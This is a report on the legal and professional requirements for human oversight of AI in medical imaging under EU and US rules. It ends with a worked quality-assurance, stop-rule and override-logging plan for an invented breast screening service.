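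The maker must design the product so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight must address risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. In imaging, such misuse could include a router sending the wrong series or a doctor treating a triage flag as a diagnosis. The maker can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. These measures must suit the risk and the product's autonomy, so software that clears X-rays without a human reader needs stronger safeguards than software that measures a nodule.

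Paragraph 4 lists five things that the product must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under clause (a), they must be able to understand the product's abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies. Accuracy figures in a manual are not enough for this. Researchers in Aberdeen could trace the jump in recall because they had results by date and machine. A hospital has less to monitor when the software shows only coloured marks.

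Clause (b) requires that staff be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the AI's output, a tendency called automation bias. The clause doesn't prescribe a screen design, so a maker might try to satisfy it with a warning. In experiments, however, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers warned them that the system was unreliable.

Under clause (c), staff must be able to interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether a displayed score is a probability.

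Clause (d) lets them decide not to use the product in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. A radiologist can disregard a false mark by leaving it out of the report, but reversing the output also means correcting whatever the product has already sent to the archive. For an autonomous product, the hospital needs a way for referring doctors to request a human reading.

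Clause (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the clinical workflow. A triage product can stop with little harm if its scans return to the ordinary queue. If an AI has replaced the second reader in breast screening, stopping it leaves mammograms with only one reading until the hospital finds more readers.

The article also requires two people to confirm certain results, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Double reading of mammograms does not come from this law.

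Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the product and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. To the extent that a hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the product's purpose. A hospital that chooses the slice thickness and reconstruction kernel controls much of the input, so its acquisition protocol affects legal compliance as well as image quality.

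### When the EU duties begin

The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. The EU amended it in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the rules. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), a law firm briefing, gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028.

Medical device makers had hoped for more than a delay. According to the industry association MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the law for each type of product, but the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on parallel duties and prevailed. Makers therefore have to meet both the AI Act and device law. A single assessment can still cover both, according to Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, the organisations that check devices before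 they go on sale in the EU. Team-NB warns that these bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act, which would add work before the deadline.

A separate revision of device law could change the arrangement again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). RAPS reports that Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said this would in effect move the AI Act's requirements into Annex I of the device regulations, which contains their general safety and performance requirements.

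On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee backed a version of this idea by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report from Calea Europeană, reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission propose rules tailored to medical AI. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. It expected the full Parliament to vote at its 14–17 December session, before negotiations with the Council.

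The committee's vote did not change the date of 2 August 2028. But if the revision becomes law before then, makers may face similar duties under a different regulation, and the powers to override and stop a product could change. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the concern is reasonable. A hospital signing a contract that runs beyond 2028 could protect itself by specifying the oversight functions it needs.

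### What US law requires of makers

In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a regulated device even if a doctor reviews every result. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that acquires, processes or analyses a medical image. A program that looks up follow-up advice for a nodule size typed in by a radiologist might qualify, but one that measures the nodule on the CT scan does not.

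The FDA's Quality Management System Regulation has applied to device makers since 2 February 2026. It replaces most of the agency's older requirements with an international standard, ISO 13485:2016. Makers must define what a product has to do, including its usability and safety requirements, and then confirm that the finished design meets users' needs. They must also control design changes, evaluate complaints and correct the causes of faults.

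The regulation sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a particular quality gate. It may help a hospital most when something goes wrong, because the manufacturer has to record and evaluate complaints, such as a report that an AI's recall rate doubled after a scanner update.

Labelling rules address image quality more directly. For triage software, the US classification rule requires the label to describe in detail the compatible imaging hardware, the imaging protocols and the requirements for input images. The label must also warn of situations, such as poor image quality, in which the product may fail or perform below its expected level. A hospital can turn a limit on slice thickness into a router rule, but a phrase such as "adequate image quality" is too vague for that, so the hospital should ask the maker how to measure it.

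Federal device rules place few duties on hospitals apart from incident reporting. They don't require a hospital to test a purchased AI product on its own images or to log overrides.

### FDA guidance on usability and planned changes

FDA guidance explains how device makers can meet legal requirements, but they may use another method that satisfies them. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, which the FDA finalized in 2016, advises makers to identify critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Makers should then watch at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group perform these tasks under realistic conditions. In imaging, one such task might be noticing that the AI has withheld a result.

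A test with 15 users is likely to reveal a screen that confuses many people. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, the test has a 79% chance of revealing it at least once, but if one in a hundred makes it, the chance is only 14%. A short test also can't show whether radiologists search less carefully after months of mostly correct AI results.

IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard, describes a similar process, from identifying hazardous mistakes to a final evaluation of the interface. The standard is voluntary, but makers can use it to support an application. Neither document specifies how many wrong AI outputs a radiologist must catch. Even when a product has a sound usability file, a hospital can therefore lack the figures it needs on how often users reject right and wrong outputs.

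The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In the plan, the manufacturer describes specific planned changes, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

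A plan might cover a new operating threshold for a new model of scanner, which could shorten the wait for a correction after a problem like Aberdeen's. However, the maker can then change a hospital's AI without staff having a new FDA clearance to alert them. Before signing a contract, a hospital should ask whether the product has such a plan, what it covers and how much notice the maker gives. Staff can then run the old and new versions on the same stored images before the update reaches patients.

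The FDA published its broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft in January 2025. It covers how manufacturers should describe an AI's inputs, performance and limits, and plan to monitor it after sale. A draft is not final policy, so manufacturers and buyers should check for a final version before relying on the details.

### The ACR-SIIM practice parameter

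Professional guidance fills part of the gap in hospitals' duties. In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written jointly with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). SIIM (2026) describes it as an "operating manual" for the whole imaging team. According to the ACR, it guides sites to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of AI products and their versions, test each product locally before use, monitor it for drift and set rules for when to stop using it.

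The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is on the college's website in an undated version, and the approved text may differ. In this version, local experts evaluate the product on local data against measures of acceptable performance that the practice has agreed beforehand. The practice should tailor these measures to its patients and to subgroups of examinations. It could sensibly group examinations by scanner, kernel and image quality, because all three considerably affected AI in laboratory tests and on past scans.

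Testing each scanner separately needs far more cases than a single overall test. Suppose a site tests an AI on 50 patients with a disease and the AI detects it in 45. The sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. If each of five scanners imaged ten of those patients and the AI detects the disease in nine of the ten from one scanner, the interval for that scanner is about 60% to 98%. The undated version gives no minimum number of cases, but suggests that data scientists can help determine one. A small site could combine its cases with phantom scans or share results with other sites that use the same scanner.

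The document also encourages makers to show whether the AI is still processing an image, has analysed it or has rejected it, and to give the reason for a rejection, such as inadequate image quality or an unsupported format. The reason matters because a technologist may be able to repeat a blurred scan while the patient is still there, whereas an unsupported format requires a change to the software or the router. Technologists who work with AI should learn what images it requires, how to judge their quality and how to correct problems.

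The wording on overrides is more cautious. Practices "may" track how often users override or modify results, to find people who need more training or products that perform poorly. A count alone doesn't show which is the problem, so the practice would also have to review the cases before deciding whether to retrain the person or replace the product.

The governance group oversees each product from selection to withdrawal. It should include at least one physician qualified to use the AI, and its members should be impartial about the product they are considering, so the undated version excludes the "clinical champion" who requests a product. A group that meets once a month can't respond to a sudden fault at night, so a site also needs to name the people who can take the product offline immediately and agree when they have to tell the group.

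The undated version leaves out AI that works only inside the scanner, such as software that speeds up MRI scans or reconstructs CT images. This separation makes it easier to assign responsibilities, but a site that turns on AI reconstruction should still repeat at least part of the acceptance test for its detection product.

The practice parameter is advice, and its preamble cautions against using it in court to judge a doctor's decisions. Courts may still consider it. The preamble cites an Iowa decision that refused to treat another ACR standard as setting a national rule, but it also quotes a judge in a 2003 Arizona case who considered such standards useful in determining the standard of care. A practice that departs substantially from the advice would be wise to record its reasons, as the preamble suggests. Some states may also require doctors to report AI output, so a practice should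 check local law.

Sites that want outside recognition can apply to ARCH-AI, the American College of Radiology (ACR)'s voluntary quality assurance programme for imaging AI. The ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* dates the programme's launch to 2024 and the recognition of its first sites outside the United States to 2026. The programme covers much the same steps as the practice parameter. A formal accreditation programme may follow, and a 2025 paper cited by AuntMinnie anticipated that the ACR council would approve it in spring 2027. Recognition shows that a site has a process for managing AI, but not that a particular product works on that site's images.

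### Recording decisions in a standard format

Counting overrides is easier if the viewing software records each one in a form other systems can read. Under IHE's AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA) profile, the software does this by creating a corrected set of results and a status record of each decision. It also sends the archive a rejection note, an instruction to hide the AI's original output. If the radiologist rejects every finding, the software creates only the status record and the rejection note.

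The reviewer can also mark a confirmed result as clinically relevant or as relevant only for quality analysis. A correct but unimportant finding can then stay out of the written report without counting as an AI error. A monitoring log limited to reported findings would leave out many of the AI's correct answers.

When a site uses AIRA to monitor performance, reviewers must document all incorrect findings, and the rest can count as accepted automatically, including findings the radiologist ignored. Suppose an AI marks 100 nodules, and a radiologist rejects 8, confirms 40 and ignores 52. If ignored marks count as accepted, 92% of the marks appear correct, compared with 83% of the 48 that the radiologist assessed. The format includes a status for unassessed results, and a hospital that wants a reliable log should use it for the 52 ignored marks.

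AIRA also leaves some responsibilities unclear. After a second review, the new reviewer's name replaces the earlier one on the confirmed results, including findings they did not originally assess. IHE doesn't specify what to do if two reviews conflict. It also leaves the reading process to the hospital, so software can follow the format without storing the radiologist's assessment from before they saw the AI's output. A site that wants to measure automation bias would have to add a step to record that assessment.

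Hospitals also have to decide who may see AI results that nobody has assessed. IHE suggests that the archive could hide them from doctors outside the department that made the images, and notes that a hospital might make an exception for emergencies.

Adoption is hard to judge. IHE published the June 2025 version for trial implementation, which lets vendors test a specification before it becomes final. The slides *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, March 2026) include AIRA in a reporting workflow but give no count of the products that support it. That same month, Sergey Morozov described rejecting AI results within the PACS as the aim of a pilot project, which suggests that the function was not yet routine. A hospital should ask for a demonstration with its own AI product and archive. The demonstration should include a rejected finding, a corrected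 measurement and an added finding, because a system that handles only complete acceptance or rejection would lose much of the useful detail.

### Which requirements have evidence behind them

Some of the measures with the strongest evidence are only recommendations for US hospitals, while one binding EU duty relies on a remedy with little evidence that it works.

| Requirement | Legal force | Evidence |
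|---|---|---|
| State which images the AI can accept | Binding on US makers of triage software | Changes in kernel or slice thickness greatly reduced detection in some tests |
| Test the AI on local images | Advice in the ACR-SIIM document | At the maker's original threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of women in Aberdeen |
| Monitor the AI after installation | Binding on EU hospitals from August 2028; ACR-SIIM advice in the US | A software update more than doubled Mia's recall rate |
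| Help users remain aware of automation bias | Binding on makers in the EU from August 2028 | Experiments show the bias, but little evidence that warnings reduce it |
| Track overrides | Optional in the undated ACR-SIIM version | Logs can reveal patterns, but a count alone can't show who was right |
| Set up a governance group and stop rules | Advice in the ACR-SIIM document | Mostly professional consensus |

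The evidence shows that serious faults occur and that local testing and monitoring can find them. It doesn't establish how many cases every site should test or how often to review the results. Those choices depend on the number of patients, the harm from a missed disease and how quickly the site could switch to reading images without the AI.

A stop rule is a limit, set in advance, at which a site withdraws a product. Without one, staff may hesitate when a fault appears, because withdrawal will slow their work or because the poor results could be due to chance, and they may have to argue about it while patients wait. A poorly chosen limit can repeatedly switch off a useful product because of random variation, so the site should first measure how much its results normally vary from week to week.

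## A worked quality and override plan for one screening service

This plan is for an invented breast screening service and covers the period from buying its AI to suspending it. The service examines 1,000 women a month on four mammography machines, its AI has a recall rate of 10%, and screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. These numbers are illustrative, and a real service would have to use its own.

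Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, as in Aberdeen's GEMINI study. If they don't recall a woman the AI flagged, a senior reader reviews her mammogram with the AI's marks on the screen. Suppose the AI flags 100 women each month and the two readers recall 20 of them, which leaves 80 for the senior reader. At the rates de Vries and colleagues reported, the senior reader would recall about 3 of the 80 and find an additional cancer every six or seven weeks.

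### Buying the product

The contract should let the service set a separate threshold for each machine and switch the AI off on individual machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI version 3.1 on 22,673 Swiss screening examinations from 2022 and 2023. With one threshold for all machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of examinations from a Siemens model and 5.0% from a Philips model. Separate thresholds cut the share flagged across all machines from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the AI still found only 27 of the 35 cancers imaged on the Philips machines. The team chose the thresholds on the same images it tested, so results on new patients could be worse.

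The service also asks for the AI's continuous score, which vendors may not supply by default. According to the GEMINI evaluation plan by de Vries and colleagues, the score was not a standard output of Mia, and the project exported it separately with data about the machine. The plan also required a validation report before the evaluation could start, and the invented service writes that condition into its contract.

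The last choice is the operating threshold. In GEMINI, a stricter threshold would have cut the senior readers' extra reviews from 1,345 to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 additional cancers. A service short of senior readers might choose the stricter threshold.

### The acceptance test

The recall rate is quick to estimate. If the AI flags 10% of 1,000 past examinations, the 95% confidence interval is about 8.1% to 11.9%. Sensitivity takes much longer, because the calculation depends on the number of cancers:

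n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139 cancers after rounding up. At 6 cancers per 1,000, the service would need about 23,000 examinations, which would take 23 months, and the machines or the AI may have changed by then.

For comparison, the 22,673 examinations in the Swiss data included 130 cancers. At the shared threshold, the AI's sensitivity was 83.8% overall (interval 76.4% to 89.7%) and 65.7% for the 35 cancers imaged on the Philips machines (interval 47.8% to 80.9%).

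*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which tested version 1.2 of Google's system, recommends 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup for a similar margin. It equates this with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But screening found 876 cancers among the study's 115,973 women, and at that rate a service would need about 20,000 to 26,000 examinations per subgroup.

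Services therefore have to pool their cases. Six services of this size could collect 139 cancers in about four months. They should use the same AI version and report results for each machine model separately, because a combined figure can hide a failure on one machine model, as the Swiss figure of 83.8% did.

They also need to agree on a pass mark in advance. If they required the AI to find 90% of the cancers, a product with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would fail about half the time. If they required 119 of 139 (just over 85%), the same product would fail about 4% of the time, and a product with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass about 6% of the time.

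Sensitivity also depends on which cancers the researchers count. Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% for cancers found at screening, but 54.1% when the researchers included cancers diagnosed within 39 months. The 90% in this plan refers to cancers found at screening.

A direct comparison of two ways of reading can need fewer cases. The GEMINI plan called for 65 cancers to test whether reading with Mia found nearly as many cancers as ordinary double reading. The plan used a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, well below the service's average of 8.6, so that the study would not end up with too few cancers. Such a test shows whether the whole programme gets worse, but the AI's own sensitivity remains uncertain.

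While the pooled test runs, the invented service runs the AI in the background without using its results. After three months, it would have about 18 cancer cases on which to check the AI. If the AI found 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 67% to 97%. That would rule out a disastrous failure but little else.

### The monthly check

With 1,000 examinations and a recall rate of 10%, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. Three standard errors either side give limits of about 7.2% to 12.8%. The limits are wider for smaller groups:

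| Examinations | Limits | A change that would usually show |
|---|---|---|
| 100, about two working days | 1% to 19% | A rise to 30% |
| 250, one machine for a month | 4.3% to 15.7% | A rise to 20% on that machine |
| 1,000, the service for a month | 7.2% to 12.8% | A rise to 15% |
| 3,000, the service for three months | 8.4% to 11.6% | A lasting rise to 12% |

A rise to 30% would produce about 30 flags in the first 100 examinations, with about a 99% chance of exceeding the limit of 19. If nothing had changed, about one in 500 blocks of 100 examinations would exceed the limit. The service completes ten blocks a month, so it can expect a false alarm about every four years.

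Staff chart each machine separately. If one machine's recall rate doubled to 20%, the rate for the whole service would rise only to 12.5%, which is within the monthly limits.

These limits allow only for chance, and real recall rates vary more. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reported that Mia's monthly recall rate in Aberdeen varied by about five percentage points on a single version of the scanner software. The invented service starts with the calculated limits and widens them if months with no known fault keep falling outside them.

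A monthly check of sensitivity would not work because the service finds only about 6 cancers a month. An AI with 90% sensitivity would miss two or more of them in about 11% of months. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would still miss fewer than two in about 42% of months.

Staff also compare the number of eligible examinations with the number of AI results every day. In GEMINI, an IT fault kept 29% of women's images from the AI, and a daily count could have revealed the fault within a day or two.

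### Scanner updates and other changes

A permanent service can't pause changes to its mammography machines the way GEMINI did, so the invented service updates one machine first. A physicist scans a breast phantom with known lesions several times before and after the update. A radiologist, a radiographer and the physicist then review patient images together. The NHS's *Guidance notes for equipment evaluation and protocol for user evaluation* sets this as the minimum team when a site evaluates new equipment.

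For the next 100 examinations on that machine, about eight working days, the AI runs but nobody uses its results. If it flags no more than 19 of them and still marks the phantom's lesions, the service starts using its results again and updates the other machines.

This check is poor at detecting a fall in the recall rate, which could mean missed cancers. With 100 examinations, a fall from 10% to 5% would still be within the limits. The limits exclude 5% only after about 325 examinations, which takes nearly six weeks on one machine. Until then, the service relies on the phantom's faintest lesions and on comparing the continuous scores from before and after the update.

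Other changes need different evidence. UK NSC's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* describes the UK National Screening Committee's work on matching the kind of evidence to the kind of change in a screening test. The invented service applies the same principle:

- For new AI software, staff run the old and new versions on the same stored examinations.
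- For a new machine model, the service repeats the pooled acceptance test. Even within one manufacturer's range, Google's system recalled 10.9% of women on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one.

### The stop rule

The clinical director decides whether to suspend the AI, and the lead radiographer is the deputy. Either can switch it off immediately, but only the director can switch it back on. They agreed these conditions before the launch:

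| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 or more flags in a block of 100 on one machine | Suspend the AI on that machine the same day |
| A monthly rate outside the limits | Investigate within two working days, and suspend the AI if nobody finds a harmless cause |
| Two missed cancers with the same apparent technical cause | Suspend the AI on every affected machine |
| A rejected result that reappears in a report or letter | Suspend all AI results until staff fix the fault |

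Suspension still leaves every woman with two human readings, because the AI has not replaced a reader.

Staff also list the women examined since the fault began. If the recall rate rose, their flags need no special treatment, because the senior reader has reviewed them or still can. If it fell, the service reruns the examinations after the repair to look for flags that should have appeared.

### The override control

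In the table, "supported" means an arrangement worked in routine screening, not that it beat an alternative. "Inferred" means the reason comes from a related finding or a technical standard. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here examined the choice.

| Element | Specification | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | AI marks appear only after both readers have stored their decisions | Supported by GEMINI |
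| Place | Accept and reject buttons sit beside each mark in the usual viewer | Inferred from German readers who bypassed alerts by using other software |
| Effort | Accepting and rejecting take one keystroke each, and neither is preselected | Untested |
| Single findings | The reader can reject one mark and keep another | Inferred from the IHE format |
| Correction | The reader can redraw an outline, change a label or add a missed finding | Inferred from the IHE format |
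| Undo | The reader can reverse a decision, and the log keeps both versions | Untested |
| Reason | The reader can choose from a short list or skip it | List supported by GEMINI; effect of asking untested |
| Urgent care | Staff can book an assessment before anyone completes the AI review | Untested |
| Removal | A rejected result disappears from the queue, report and patient record | Inferred from the IHE format for the archive; untested for the rest |
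| Retention | The log keeps the original result, with restricted access | Inferred from the IHE format |

The service makes accepting and rejecting a mark take equal effort, even though dismissing a real cancer does more harm than an unnecessary recall. Extra clicks to reject a mark would slow down the many correct rejections, and a tired reader might accept a mark to avoid them. Instead, the service asks a second senior reader to check rejections of the AI's highest-scoring 1% of examinations, about ten a month at most. This rule is also untested.

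The control is in the usual viewer partly to save time. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' standards, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*, departments should build AI into reporting without adding to radiologists' burden.

The invented service takes its list of reasons from GEMINI and adds "image unsuitable". In GEMINI, six reasons covered 97.4% of the cases in which senior readers rejected Mia's flags: no notable change since an earlier mammogram (53.6%), benign features (30.2%), calcium in blood vessels (7.0%), effects of surgery (2.6%), no visible lesion (2.4%) and an earlier assessment that had ruled out cancer (1.6%).

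Removing a rejected result is the hardest part to build. The IHE format covers only AI results stored as DICOM objects, so it can hide a result in the archive but not in other systems. In GEMINI, the software also sent a yes-or-no AI result to the screening database. A result can also remain on paper, which eight of the nine services interviewed for the study of Google's system relied on to move cases from one step to the next. Before launch, staff reject a result for a test patient and then look for it in the queue, the report, the patient record and the letter.

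### What the log records

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Examination | Coded patient and examination numbers, date, views, retakes |
| Machine | Location, model, software version, exposure, compression, breast thickness |
| Image quality | Quality gate result, type of fault, reader's judgement |
| AI | Product, version, threshold, continuous score, location of each mark |
| Times | Image taken, AI result ready, AI result first displayed, each decision, letter sent |
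| Decisions | Readers' decisions before seeing the AI, status of each mark, reason, every change and who made it |
| Removal | Confirmation from the queue, report and patient record |
| Outcome | Recall, biopsy, result of any rereading, later cancer |

The times are useful only if the systems' clocks agree, and IHE requires software that records these decisions to synchronise its clock. The service keeps every reviewer's name in its own log, because the IHE format replaces the first reviewer's name after a second review.

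The "prevalence of correct results", one of IHE's suggested alarm measures, would be misleading for this service because it leaves out rejected findings. It divides accepted findings by the sum of accepted and modified ones, so a month with 3 accepted flags, 77 rejected and none modified would score 100%. The service instead charts the share of reviewed flags that the senior reader rejected, which would be 96% for that month.

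### The audit

Each month, two rereaders look at a sample of examinations without seeing the AI's output, the earlier decisions or which group an examination came from. In the table, we assume that the readers recall 45 women a month, 25 of them without an AI flag.

| AI result and decision | Women a month | Reread |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, senior reader rejected the flag | 77 | 20 at random |
| Flagged, senior reader accepted the flag | 3 | All 3 |
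| Flagged, readers had already recalled her | 20 | None, because further tests give the answer |
| Not flagged, readers recalled her | 25 | None, for the same reason |
| Not flagged, readers agreed | 875 | 20 at random |

Staff add five known cancers from past years to check that the rereaders are paying attention, which brings the total to 48 examinations. At 59 seconds a reading, the average that de Vries and colleagues cite, the two rereaders would together need about an hour and a half. If either rereader would recall a woman whom the service had cleared, a third senior reader decides within a week whether to call her back.

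The results need scaling up because the rereaders would see only 240 of the about 924 flags the senior reader would reject over a year. If they judged 3 of those 240 rejections wrong, the estimate for the whole year would be 924 × 3/240, or about 12 wrong rejections. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 33, so one year's audit can't show a small improvement or decline.

The sample of unflagged women is even less informative. If 2 in 1,000 had a visible cancer that everyone missed, 240 rereadings would find none about 62% of the time. So the service also links its records to a cancer registry, as Blum and colleagues did, and reviews every cancer diagnosed between screening rounds.

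### A blurred mammogram

A 58-year-old woman moves during the last of her four pictures. Software at the machine detects the blur while she is still in the room, so the radiographer repositions her and takes a fifth picture. This quality check has to run at the machine because a woman may have left by the time the AI result arrives. In the study of Google's system, the result arrived a median of 17.7 minutes after the examination.

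The retake brings the exam to five images, but neither Mia nor Google's system accepts more than the four standard views. The radiographer marks the blurred image as replaced, and the router sends only the other four to the AI, while the archive keeps all five.

The new picture is sharper but still blurred near the chest wall. The gate passes it, and the AI returns a normal result. Two days later, the first reader decides the picture is unreadable and requests a technical recall, so the woman gets an appointment for new pictures instead of a letter saying her result is normal. The software changes the AI result to "unable to assess" and hides the normal result so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that she is healthy.

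The service logs this as an error by the gate. In GEMINI, 1.0% of examinations were technical recalls, so the invented service can expect about ten a month. If several come from one machine, the lead radiographer checks the machine and how staff use it.

### A wrong positive

A 63-year-old woman has four clear pictures, and both readers decide not to recall her. But the AI has outlined two regions in her right breast, so her examination moves to the senior reader's queue. The service holds her letter for no more than 72 hours, the longest delay the GEMINI plan allowed for these extra reviews. If the deadline approaches without a decision, the software alerts the clinical director.

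The first outline surrounds calcium in a blood vessel. The senior reader rejects it with one keystroke and selects the reason. The second outline surrounds a patch of tissue that looks the same on the woman's mammogram from three years earlier. This AI, like Mia, does not use earlier mammograms. The reader accepts this outline by mistake, undoes the decision and rejects it. The log records all three actions.

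The software then removes the examination from the queue, hides both marks in the archive and clears the AI's recall advice from the patient record. The report and letter contain only the readers' normal result. Audit staff can still open the original marks.

The next month, the random sample includes her examination, and both rereaders decide not to recall her. The log records that they agreed with the override, but not that it was correct. If doctors diagnose cancer in that patch before her next screening, the service reopens the case and compares the old images with the new ones to decide whether the senior reader could have seen the cancer.
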